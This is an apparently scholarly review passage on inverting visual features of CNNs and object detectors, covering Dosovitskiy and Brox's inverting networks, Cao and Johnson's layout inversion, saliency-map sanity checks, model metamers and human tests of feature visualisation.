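Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, which takes features as input and outputs an image. For fc8, the network expands the 1,000 scores through three fully connected layers into a 4 by 4 grid. It then doubles the grid five times, to 128 by 128 pixels, applying learned filters at each stage. They trained it on ImageNet photographs to minimise the squared difference between its output g(φ) and the true image:

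Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(φᵢ)‖²

The best answer under this rule is the average of all the photographs that could have produced φ, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a pixel is 100 in half of those photographs and 200 in the other half. A guess of 100 or 200 gives an average squared error of 5,000, while a guess of 150 gives 2,500. The network therefore blurs whatever the features leave uncertain. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this blur to judge which details the features determine, at least for ordinary photographs, since those details stay sharp.

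The averaged picture may not be an image that could have produced φ, because a blurred edge may have different features from a sharp edge in any of its possible positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method finds individual images whose features roughly match φ, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's averages the images likely to have produced it.

Once trained, the network takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for gradient descent. It also works on descriptors that are not differentiable, because it does not use derivatives of the features.

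#### Results for HOG

The pixel errors for HOG were very different from the feature errors above. Here 1 is the average distance between two photographs:

| Method | Pixel error |
|---|---|
| Paired dictionary | 0.61 |
| Gradient descent | 0.63 |
| Trained network | 0.24 |

Gradient descent matched the HOG features much better than the paired dictionary did, but it loses this advantage when the images are compared pixel by pixel. Each comparison favours the method designed for it, since gradient descent minimises feature error and the trained network minimises pixel error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge. The pixel score also counts overall brightness, which HOG removes and neither of the older methods was designed to recover.

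The trained network usually reconstructed the brightness correctly. Dosovitskiy and Brox suspected that traces of the brightness had survived normalisation, so they multiplied the input's pixel values by 10 and by 0.1, but the reconstruction hardly changed. They think the network adds up gradients over long distances and also recognises some of what is in the picture. The network often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left some people grey and sometimes used the wrong colour.

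Like the paired dictionary's colours, these are educated guesses, but the network could produce good ones only if the HOG features contained relevant information. HOG features combined with a good knowledge of photographs therefore determine much more of an image than the paired dictionary had shown. This strengthens the suspicion that better pictures would have raised people's scores in the HOGgles study.

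#### Results for AlexNet

The network's reconstructions from the convolutional layers look very like the original, with less fine detail at each successive layer. The error roughly doubles between the fifth convolutional layer and fc6. Even the blurred reconstructions from fc8 show the right colours and the approximate position of large objects.

This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose inversions of the deepest layers lose both. The difference probably lies in the priors. Their smoothness penalty does not favour a pink flamingo over a purple one, or one flamingo over three, as long as the features match. The trained network has learned which images are likely, so if most photographs with these features show one pink bird on the left, it produces a blurred pink bird on the left.

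Somebody studying a detector's mistakes can learn different things from the two results. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures are examples of images that the later layers can hardly distinguish from the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox's show how much of the original could be estimated from the same features, given knowledge of what real images look like. The first kind of image might fool a detector that still has enough information to handle nearly all real photographs.

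Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested where this information is held. They changed the colour of a red apple to green and to blue, and could recover the colour from fc8 each time. Removing the five highest category scores made little difference to the reconstructions, so most of the information was in the small scores of the other categories. In fc6, replacing every non-zero value with the same number made hardly any difference.

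The apple experiment shows that an inversion may not explain a classifier's decision. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, but the picture came mostly from the other scores, so features can contain information that the decision doesn't use.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested whether the blur came from their inverting network rather than from AlexNet. They trained the two networks together, so that AlexNet's weights could change to make reconstruction easier, and could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. This layer is therefore large enough to hold nearly the whole image, and the ordinary AlexNet loses the detail because it was trained to classify.

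#### Sharper pictures from a learned prior

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a new inverting network to produce sharper pictures by minimising the sum of three penalties. The first is pixel error, which they kept because it made training stable. The second is the distance between the features of the output and those of the original. Small shifts in the image change this distance little, but many unnatural images also have the right features, so using it alone produces artefacts. The third comes from another network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the outputs from real photographs. This penalty is lower when the discriminator classifies an output as real.

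The reconstructions from AlexNet's deep layers became sharp and natural-looking, but harder to use as evidence of what the features encode. In the earlier pictures, a blurred area showed that the features did not determine what was there. With the discriminator, the network fills the same area with plausible detail, and viewers cannot tell from the picture which details the features determined.

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues say that researchers then made little use of inverse networks for newer vision models, partly because each layer needed its own computationally intensive training run.

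### Several inversions of one feature

In the 2015 version of the HOGgles article, Vondrick and colleagues took a different approach to ambiguity. Mahendran and Vedaldi restarted their search and hoped for variety, while Vondrick and colleagues asked for it directly. Their program looks for images x₁ to x_N that minimise

Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − φ‖² + γ Σ S(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of images, and S is large when the two are alike. A larger γ gives more varied pictures that match the features less well. The similarity is

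S(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢᵀ A xⱼ)² = (Cxᵢ · Cxⱼ)², with A = CᵀC

The matrix C defines the affinity and selects the property that should vary. For the colour affinity, Cx is the average red, green and blue of the image. For the edge affinity, it lists the brightness differences between nearby pixels. Another affinity compares only a chosen part of the image. Squaring the product keeps a photographic negative from counting as extremely dissimilar, so the program does not return one as a "different" image.

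Solving for all the images at once is difficult, so the program finds them one by one with the paired dictionary. The first is the usual inversion. Each later one must match φ while differing from all the earlier ones.

Vondrick and colleagues tested this on pool5 features from AlexNet, using 2,000 windows around objects in the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation photographs. The inversions were blurry but kept the rough shapes and colours. With the colour affinity, a cat and the floor under it changed slightly in hue from one picture to the next. The edge affinity shifted some outlines, often so little that the researchers printed difference maps to make the shifts visible.

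They compared the method with two simpler ones. Adding random noise to φ before each inversion gave nearly identical images. Preventing the reuse of dictionary atoms gave different images, but their features did not match well. At a given distance between the features of the first two inversions, the colour affinity produced the largest differences between the images.

This shows that the method produces more variety than its rivals, but not how much variety pool5 allows. One of the measures divides the second inversion's feature error by the first's, and a ratio of 1 could mean that both inversions are close to φ or that both are equally far from it. The method also builds every image as a weighted sum of dictionary atoms, which rules out many images that gradient descent could reach. The small changes in hue and outline are therefore best read as the minimum variety that pool5 allows.

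### Objects that people found in random features

*Learning visual biases from human imagination*, which Vondrick co-wrote and which was discussed earlier, also showed people inverted CNN features. The researchers inverted random pool5 vectors as well as random HOG vectors, and people found objects in the resulting images. Each category's template is the average of the vectors in which people reported the object, minus the average of the rest.

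The inverted CNN template for cars shows a vehicle-like shape on a dark road under a lighter sky. The one for fire hydrants is red, with an arm on each side. When workers looked for sports balls, the template from workers in India is red, like a cricket ball, and the one from workers in the United States is orange or brown, like a basketball or an American football.

The researchers then used the templates to find objects in real photographs from PASCAL VOC 2011, with added photographs of fire hydrants. They also trained a support vector machine on a single photograph of each object plus the usual background pictures. In addition, they trained a combined version whose weights had to point in roughly the same direction as the template. The table gives the AP for CNN features, out of 100, from *Learning visual biases from human imagination*.

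| Category | Chance | Template from noise | One real example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7.3 | 27.5 | 11.6 | 29.0 |
| Person | 32.3 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 69.3 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Bottle | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Television | 2.6 | 23.8 | 38.6 | 43.1 |

For cars, people and fire hydrants, a template made from noise worked better than a classifier trained on one real example. This is good evidence that people can learn something true about CNN features from their inversions. If the images had been unrelated to the feature vectors, people's answers would have sorted the vectors at random and the templates would have performed at chance. The templates worked even though the images were blurry, but it took many thousands of judgements to average out the noise.

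The result does not show that a single inversion is reliable. Each template combines very many weak hints, while somebody trying to explain a false alarm has only one window and one feature vector. The vectors were also random and may not resemble those of any photograph.

### The detector test that was not run

By 2015, Vondrick and colleagues could invert CNN features and show several inversions of each, and they knew how to run a study with thousands of judgements. They did not take the obvious next step of repeating their analysis of false alarms on R-CNN. Early in their article's discussion of detectors, they explain: "Due to our budget for experiments, we focus on HOG features." The inverted false alarms, the work with people standing in for a detector, and the pictures of templates all concern HOG.

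Mahendran and Vedaldi, and Dosovitskiy and Brox, inverted networks trained to classify whole photographs and did not examine a detector's errors. Some of their results also apply to detectors, because one version of R-CNN used pool5 features from such a network without further training. The most accurate versions used fine-tuned networks, whose features could have been different.

The test would also have been harder to interpret for R-CNN than it was for HOG. A HOG detector has one set of features, and everything after them is learned. With R-CNN, the answer could depend on the layer. If R-CNN mistook sea water for a car, the pool5 inversion might still look like water while the fc7 inversion looked like a car. The early features would then contain the information the detector needed, and the later ones would have lost it. Because training sets the weights of all these layers, an error in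 fc7 is a fault in both the features and the learning.

A convincing picture would not have been enough, just as it was not enough for HOG. A proper test would have compared inversions of false alarms with inversions of real detections, measured how well each matched its target features, and checked whether people could tell the two groups apart. As of 2016, nobody had published such a test for a CNN detector, so it was still unknown whether these detectors' false alarms also look like the objects the detectors report.

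## Inverting complete convolutional detectors, 2021

In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) inverted four of the CNN detectors that succeeded R-CNN. Their method, which they called layout inversion, started from a detector's final output, a list of categories and boxes, and searched for an image that would make the detector report that list. Vondrick and colleagues had instead started from the features of one window in a photograph, so the pictures from the two methods are evidence of different things.

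### One-stage and two-stage detectors

R-CNN ran its network separately on each of about 2,000 regions. Its successors compute features once for the whole image and use them to evaluate many candidate boxes.

A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classifies them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses a small network for the first stage, which slides over a grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 21,600 per image. For each anchor, the network predicts how likely the box is to contain an object and how to move and stretch the box to fit it. The second stage takes the best few hundred of the resulting boxes, called proposals, predicts a category for each and adjusts the box again. Mask R-CNN extends Faster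 R-CNN by also predicting a mask that shows which pixels belong to the object.

A one-stage detector skips the proposals and predicts categories for all the candidates at once. RetinaNet, from Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, does this for about 100,000 anchors. Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, worked out the number for YOLOv4, a faster one-stage detector. It has three grids with three anchors at each position:

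(13² + 26² + 52²) × 3 = 10,647

Each anchor gets four numbers for the box, one for confidence that an object is present, and 80 for the COCO categories. FCOS, another one-stage detector, has no anchors and predicts a box directly from each point in its grids.

Nearly all of these candidates are background, so the detector has to reduce them to a short list. RetinaNet discards candidates that score below 0.05 and keeps at most 1,000 from each of its five grids. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates, using an IoU threshold of 0.5.

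### Why the usual search fails

Gradient descent had worked on AlexNet because small changes to the pixels cause small, measurable changes in the features. A detector's final list can change abruptly. A car candidate appears in it only when its score reaches 0.05, so raising the score from 0.03 to 0.04 leaves the list unchanged. The derivative is zero there and gives no indication that the search is moving in the right direction.

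Non-maximum suppression causes a similar problem. It can remove a box that scored 0.80 because a neighbouring box scored 0.81, and the final list doesn't show how close the scores were. A two-stage detector also makes a selection like this partway through, when its first stage chooses proposals.

This obstacle is smaller for some newer detectors. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report that most CNN detectors still use non-maximum suppression, but that YOLOv10, their own YOLO26 and the transformer detectors derived from DETR learn to produce one box per object without it. Anyone inverting one of these detectors would still have to decide which candidate should become which object.

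### Layout inversion step by step

Let F be the detector, I an image and L the target layout. The obvious approach is to look for

I* = argmin ℓ(F(I), L) + R(I)

where ℓ penalises differences between the detector's list and the target, and R is the image prior. Gradient descent cannot solve this because F includes the steps that block the gradient. Cao and Johnson therefore split a one-stage detector into two parts, F(I) = f(Φ(I)). Φ is the neural network, which outputs scores and a box for every candidate, and f is the selection that follows.

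They then introduced a second unknown, Z, with one entry for each candidate. The entries are "pseudo-targets", values that the network's raw outputs ought to have. The search now minimises

ℓ(f(Z), L) + λ d(Z, Φ(I)) + R(I)

Here ℓ is zero if f turns Z into exactly the target layout, and infinite otherwise. The distance d measures how far the network's real outputs are from Z, and λ sets its weight. Since f now applies only to Z, the program never needs its derivative. It alternates between Z and the image:

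1. It runs the network on the current image and copies the outputs into Z.
2. For each object in the target layout, it finds the candidate whose box has the highest IoU with the target box, and gives that candidate the target's category and box.
3. It marks every other candidate that would survive the selection as background and leaves the rest as they are.
4. It holds Z fixed and changes the pixels by one step of gradient descent, to reduce λd + R.

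The program does this 1,000 times. The alternation comes from a standard optimisation technique, the alternating direction method of multipliers. However, the rule for choosing Z is a heuristic, so the only way to know whether the search succeeded is to run the detector on the finished image.

The distance d has a part for categories and a part for boxes. The category part is cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the right answer has probability p. The box part is based on generalised IoU (GIoU), which subtracts a penalty from the ordinary IoU for empty space between the boxes:

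GIoU = IoU − (area of the smallest box enclosing both − area they cover together) / (area of the enclosing box)

The loss is 1 − GIoU. Ordinary IoU is zero for any two boxes that do not overlap, however far apart they are, so it gives no gradient for moving them closer together. For two 40 by 40 pixel boxes side by side, the GIoU loss falls from 1.2 to 1.11 as the gap between them narrows from 20 pixels to 10.

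The image prior combines two terms that Mahendran and Vedaldi had used, a smoothness penalty and a limit on extreme pixel values. The program also blurs the image periodically.

For two-stage detectors, the program keeps one set of pseudo-targets for each stage. An additional loss improves the proposals, because the second stage can only detect an object if the first has proposed a box for it.

#### One iteration with one box

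Suppose the target is a single car in a 40-by-40-pixel box, and the network produces only three candidates. Their scores for every category except car are zero.

| Candidate | Output for the current image | Entry in Z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car, score 0.30, box 4 pixels too far right | Car, exact box | 1.20 + 0.18 |
| B | Dog, score 0.60, box 20 pixels too far right | Background | 0.92 |
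| C | Car, score 0.02, box somewhere else | Unchanged | Nothing to correct |

With a threshold of 0.05, the detector would report a car and a dog. Candidate A fits the target box best, with an IoU of 36/44 = 0.82, so it becomes the car. Its category loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20 and its box loss is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. B would also be selected, so it has to become background, which adds a loss of −ln(1 − 0.60) = 0.92. C is already below the threshold, so it adds no loss. If both parts of d have a weight of 1, the total is 2.30.

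The program calculates how each pixel affects this total and the prior, then takes one step. Perhaps A's score rises to 0.34 and its box moves a pixel closer, while B's score falls to 0.55. Their losses now add up to 2.02. But the change that made A look more like a car may also have raised C's score to 0.07. C would now appear in the list, so the next version of Z marks it as background and adds a loss of 0.07. The program has to keep updating Z because raising one object's score can add others to the list.

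### Testing the images on other detectors

Cao and Johnson inverted layouts from the COCO validation photographs using RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and FCOS. The resulting images often show recognisable details, such as the shoes, trousers and faces of people, the windows and lights of cars, and the ears and hooves of a horse. People take different poses depending on whether they are under an umbrella, on a horse or next to a table in the layout.

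For a numerical test, they inverted 1,000 layouts with each detector and ran all the detectors on the resulting images. The table gives box AP out of 100, following COCO's rules, which average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector that made the images | Tested on RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 91.6 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.6 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 75.1 |
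| Mask R-CNN, boxes only | 69.4 | 86.3 | 94.3 | 69.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes and masks | 63.1 | 82.0 | 93.6 | 63.0 |
| FCOS | 56.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 95.3 |

When only boxes are given, each detector scores between 91.6 and 95.3 on its own images, so the search works. Cao and Johnson attribute the remaining errors mainly to box positions, especially for small objects. A 20-pixel-wide box shifted one pixel sideways has an IoU of 19/21, or about 0.90, which fails the strictest threshold.

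These scores are far higher than detectors achieve on photographs. The original RetinaNet, with the same kind of backbone (the part of the network that computes the features), had an AP of 35.7 on real COCO pictures, and even the largest YOLO26 model reaches only 57.5. Photographs contain half-hidden objects and objects the annotators missed. Inversion makes every object in the layout as easy as possible for the detector to find and removes anything else it would report. So a transfer score of 59.4 does not mean that Faster R-CNN interprets RetinaNet's pictures better than photographs.

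#### What transfer between detectors shows

Cao and Johnson reasoned that two detectors that use similar visual cues should recognise each other's images. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN do, with scores of about 86 in both directions, which is unsurprising because they share nearly all their design. Cao and Johnson also concluded that images transfer less well between one-stage and two-stage detectors.

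The table only partly supports this. The two one-stage detectors do not recognise each other's images especially well either, with scores of 61.0 and 56.2. Both do better on images from Faster R-CNN, at 74.6 and 75.1. Transfer also differs by direction, so it must reflect more than how similar two detectors are. RetinaNet scores 74.6 on Faster R-CNN's images, while Faster R-CNN scores 59.4 on RetinaNet's. Some detectors seem to produce images that are easier for all the others to recognise.

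Better-looking images do not transfer better to other detectors either. Cao and Johnson found FCOS's pictures finer than RetinaNet's, but the other detectors recognised FCOS's less well. Adding masks to the target layout made Mask R-CNN's pictures more faithful to the original photographs but lowered the other three detectors' scores by four to six points.

#### Whether the visible cues are the ones the detector uses

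When a detector reports a car in a picture that shows wheels, faint patterns in the picture may matter more than the wheels, so the picture alone doesn't show that the detector recognises cars by their wheels. Suppose a detector reports a car when its evidence adds up to at least 5, and the wheels contribute 2 while a barely visible texture contributes 6. The detector would still report a car with the wheels removed, but would miss it if only the wheels were there.

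The search is likely to produce such patterns because it changes whatever pixels improve the score. *DORA* (2022) describes such noise as a weakness of early activation-maximisation images that later methods reduce, for instance by randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each step. Blurring and smoothness penalties also reduce it, but nobody can tell by looking at a picture how much is left.

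Transfer is a partial check, since a pattern that exploits the exact weights of one detector is less likely to work on another. But all four detectors use the same type of backbone, a ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid, and were trained on COCO, so they could share weaknesses as well as useful features of cars. A more direct test would be to erase the wheels from the inversion and see whether the detector still detects the car.

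### Separating category, box and mask

Mask R-CNN's second stage has separate outputs for the category, the box and the mask. Cao and Johnson inverted them one at a time by leaving the other losses out:

- The category output gave parts of the object without a clear overall structure, much like pictures from classifiers.
- The box output gave blobs in the right places with a rough outline, such as the body and beak of a bird.
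- The mask output gave accurate boundaries but lost the inside of the object, including the bird's eye and feathers.

They suggested that the part of the network that predicts categories relies on local cues such as texture, while the part that predicts boxes relies on boundaries and overall structure. They checked this on real photographs using heat maps, which highlighted animal heads and fur for the category, and edges and corners for the box.

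Limberg and colleagues found a similar division in YOLOv4. They averaged heat maps over 15 photographs of people at each position, because single maps were too noisy. The outputs for horizontal position and width depended on a wide area reaching towards the object's left and right borders, while those for vertical position and height depended on a tall area. The outputs for category and confidence depended more on the centre. This agreement is fairly good evidence, because the study used a different detector and no synthesised images.

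The division matters for explaining false alarms, because an inversion that explains why the detector reported "car" may not explain why it put the box where it did. A HOG template has one score, and the position of its window largely determines the box. In these newer detectors, a box could be wrong because of a background edge that had little effect on the category.

The mask results also show that a box only weakly constrains shape. When Mask R-CNN was inverted using boxes alone and then predicted masks for the resulting images, its mask AP was only 26.8, compared with 85.1 when the target included masks. Many different shapes fit the same box, and nothing in the search favoured the one in the original photograph.

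### Objects that nobody asked for

In another experiment, Cao and Johnson maximised the score of a single anchor for one category and ignored all the other outputs. This is activation maximisation, with no layout to match. The requested object appeared along with others. Broccoli appeared next to a carrot, and a bed and a couch appeared below a dog and a cat.

To count these extra objects, they made 1,000 images per category, each from a different random start. They then ran the detector on the images and counted any other category it detected with a confidence above 0.5. Surfboards appeared in most of RetinaNet's images of a person. People appeared in more than 20% of the images of a bed, but beds rarely appeared in images of people. The positions also made sense, with surfboards and boats below the person and birds and umbrellas above.

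The search favours whatever raises the score, and a rare object can be strong evidence. These figures therefore do not estimate how often objects occur together, since most photographs of people contain no surfboard. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show a person, and that surfboards appear in 15 of those 500 and in one of the other 500. Only 3% of the photographs of people contain a surfboard, but the presence of a surfboard raises the probability of a person from 50% to 94%.

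Cao and Johnson concluded that detectors learn which objects belong together and probably also use this knowledge for recognition. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It also used the same detector to make the images and count the objects in them, so what RetinaNet detects as a surfboard might not look like one to another detector or to a person.

Evidence from real photographs makes the second claim more plausible. Petsiuk and colleagues used their heat-map method, D-RISE, to show that detectors use context. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad write that a detector might recognise a frisbee mainly from the dog beside it. A method called L-CRP can expose this dependence by tracing the detection back to particular concepts inside the network.

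If context affects detections, the cause of a false alarm may lie outside the reported box, and inverting only the features inside the box could miss it. With HOG, everything that could raise the score was in or near the window. In Faster R-CNN, each first-stage prediction uses a square of the image 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the network, even if the box is much smaller.

### Small and large objects

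Cao and Johnson repeated the single-anchor experiment at five sizes, from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels. Small objects had a clear overall shape and a suitable setting, such as a car on a road. Medium-sized objects had clear parts in the right places, such as a dog's face and legs. The largest objects broke up into disconnected parts and textures. In the full layout inversions, large objects broke up more with the one-stage detectors than with the two-stage detectors.

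The researchers inferred from this that detectors rely on shape and context for small objects and on texture for large ones. They tested this with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. They repainted every annotated object in COCO's 2017 validation photographs, one at a time, and left the background unchanged. Then they measured how the repainting affected the scores and boxes from RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

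The category probability fell for objects of all sizes, but much more for large ones. The IoU of the boxes changed less and improved slightly, perhaps because repainting sharpened the object's outline. This agrees with the separate inversions, in which texture mattered for the category and outlines for the box. Faster R-CNN's probabilities fell a little less than RetinaNet's, which suggests it depends slightly less on texture.

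The test used real objects, so it is better evidence than the synthesised images alone, but it does not separate the effects of texture and context. The detector can still use the road around a repainted car that takes up little of the photograph, but hardly any road is visible when the car fills the picture. The larger drop for large objects could therefore come from the changed texture or from the lack of context. Repainting the background instead would help to tell these apart.

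### How this differs from the HOG experiments

Vondrick and colleagues inverted the features of a patch of sea water. Inverting a complete detector starts instead from a target layout, which contains only a category and four box coordinates for each object. Everything else in the picture comes from the detector's weights and the image prior.

Layout inversion therefore cannot explain a particular false alarm. If RetinaNet mistook the same sea water for a car, the target layout would be the label "car" and the box's position, so the resulting picture would contain no information about the water.

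Cao and Johnson took their layouts from COCO's annotations and did not invert any false alarms. They judged the pictures themselves and did not test whether other people could recognise the objects or predict a detector's mistakes from them, though researchers have since run such tests on synthesised images from other networks. Cao and Johnson's work shows that the later detectors can be inverted, and gives some evidence about which cues they use. It does not show whether the features of the detectors' false alarms resemble those of real objects.

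### Heat maps become the usual explanation

Most researchers who wanted to explain a particular detection used heat maps. In their survey, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad sort the methods for explaining detectors into four main groups, according to whether they cover parts of the image, use gradients, trace a score backwards through the network or build a graph of object parts. None of the groups includes inversion. They also counted Google Scholar results containing both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection", which rose from 1,070 in 2022 to 3,680 in 2024, although many of those articles probably mention the subject only in passing.

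D-RISE is an example of the methods that cover parts of the image. It hides random parts of the photograph, runs the detector and compares the new detections with the one to be explained, using the overlap of the boxes, the similarity of the category scores and, where available, the confidence that an object is present. It repeats this with many random masks and adds the masks up, weighting each by this similarity. A mask that leaves only the left half of an object visible and gives a similarity of 0.8 gets four times the weight of one that leaves only the right half visible and gives 0.2.

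Unlike layout inversion, a heat map can be used on a particular false alarm, but it can still mislead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods gave similar maps whatever the network had learned, much as a simple edge detector would. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these failures may come from the tasks used in the tests, but agreed that evaluating heat maps remains a basic problem.

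In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to detectors by replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the maps changed as they should. All four of their methods scored 7 out of 7 with the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with another, SSD. With Faster R-CNN, two versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1 because a chequered pattern remained in the maps. The researchers concluded that map quality depended more on the detector than on the method. They judged the maps by eye on only 15 images, so the exact scores matter less than the failure with Faster R-CNN.

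The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. One common measure is the share of the heat that falls inside the object's box. Another is how quickly the detection disappears as the highlighted pixels are removed. In COCO results collected by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, a method called FSOD scored 0.791 on the first measure and D-RISE only 0.163. On the second, where lower is better, D-RISE scored 0.047 and FSOD 0.065. Any heat outside the box lowers the first score, even if the detector used the dog to recognise the frisbee.

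Even an accurate heat map shows where a detector attends but generally not which concepts it finds there (*PIEDet*, 2026). L-CRP partly addresses this by displaying example images for each concept, but it does not show everything that the features contain.

A heat map of the false car detection in the sea might highlight the same band of waves whether the features or the last layer's weights caused the error.

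## Whether people can learn from synthesised images, 2020–2026

People named the right object in 38% of HOG inversions, compared with 5% expected from guessing. That result was the main reason to trust the car-like picture of the sea. From 2020, researchers ran comparable tests on deep networks, but nearly all the tests were on classifiers, and most evaluated activation maximisation instead of inversion.

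### Images that match a network's features

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the test most similar to the one on HOG. They recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of a network, then searched for another image with nearly the same activations. Like Tatu and colleagues, they called such images metamers.

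Their search starts from noise and takes 24,000 steps of gradient descent. They kept a result only if its activations matched those of the photograph much better than the activations of randomly paired photographs match each other, and if the network put the result and the photograph in the same category.

The photographs showed 400 objects from 16 categories, such as cars, bears and chairs. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In a laboratory version of the task, people got 89% of ordinary photographs right.

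Metamers from the early stages of a network looked much like the original photographs. People recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages and were near chance at the last ones, although the networks still classified the images correctly. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Recognition fell in this way for all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, which had 22 and 21 participants. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

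#### What changes without an image prior

Feather and colleagues deliberately used no image prior. A small example shows the effect. Suppose a layer records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, which is 10 for the photograph. The search starts from noise with values (3, 9), which average 6. Both pixels affect the average equally, so gradient descent raises both by 4 and stops at (7, 13). The features now match, but the difference between the pixels is left over from the noise. Adding a smoothness penalty would remove the difference and give (10, 10).

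Real networks are more complicated, but here too nothing pushes the search to correct image details that the layer ignores. Without a prior, the experiment therefore tests whether a network ignores differences that matter to people. Adding a prior changes the test to whether someone who knows what photographs look like could identify the object from the features.

A network can fail the first test and pass the second. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a network's features may distinguish nearly all photographs from each other even if each photograph shares its features with countless noisy images. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions from AlexNet's last layer are an example. Near-chance recognition of metamers therefore does not show that the features lack information about the object. The recognition rate for metamers also cannot be compared directly with the 38%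 for HOG, because the HOG pictures were made with a prior and the metamers were not.

The version with a prior is more relevant for explaining a detector's false alarms, because detectors run on photographs. But the experimenter then has to find out how much of the recognisable content came from the prior.

Feather and colleagues tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness prior on AlexNet. With it, people recognised more of the synthesised images, but still far fewer than ordinary photographs. The features also tended to match less well. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 images from an early layer passed the checks.

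#### Recognition by other networks

The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers made from a standard network's late layers. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a late layer ignores therefore seems to be specific to its network.

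If the same relation holds for detectors, a transfer test like Cao and Johnson's, which runs a second detector on an inversion, would be an easy way to predict whether people will recognise it. The second detector should have a different backbone, since the four detectors in their experiment all shared one design.

People might have their own peculiarities, but researchers can't find them by running gradient descent on a brain. *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using feedback from human observers instead.

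### Adversarially trained networks

Changing the network helped more than smoothing the image. A carefully chosen change to a photograph, too small for people to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training generates such changes while the network is learning and trains it to classify the altered photographs correctly.

Feather and colleagues tested five vision networks trained in this way, and people recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still failed to recognise many metamers from the late stages.

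Resistance to adversarial attacks does not fully explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between this resistance and the recognisability of metamers was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. One modified version of AlexNet smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and another had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two resisted attacks equally well, but people recognised the smoothing version's metamers much more often.

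An adversarially trained detector might well be easier to invert into clear pictures. But its features would differ from an ordinary detector's, and its false alarms probably would too, so its pictures would not explain the ordinary detector's mistakes.

### Predicting what activates a unit

People can recognise an object in a picture without learning anything about the network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether activation maximisation helps people predict a network's behaviour. They used the Inception V1 classifier and the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. A "unit" in their study was a whole channel, meaning one filter's responses averaged over the image.

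In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either synthetic or real photographs from ImageNet. Participants did better with real examples than with synthetic ones, although the researchers had expected the real examples to be a simple baseline.

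In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues then tried a task that should have favoured synthetic images. Photographs of dog eyes nearly always include the rest of the dog, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or the whole face. An optimised image could in principle show only the part the unit responds to.

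The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Fifty online workers took part in each condition.

| Task | No examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
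|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 10 participants | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same in a second experiment, 23 participants | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| The same with only one example image | Not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. Synthetic images clearly helped people choose between two photographs. In the covering task they added only about seven points, no more than ordinary photographs did. Choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63% and required no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only one to six points better than the online workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' results.

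One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. This argument is even stronger for detectors, because their false alarms occur on photographs.

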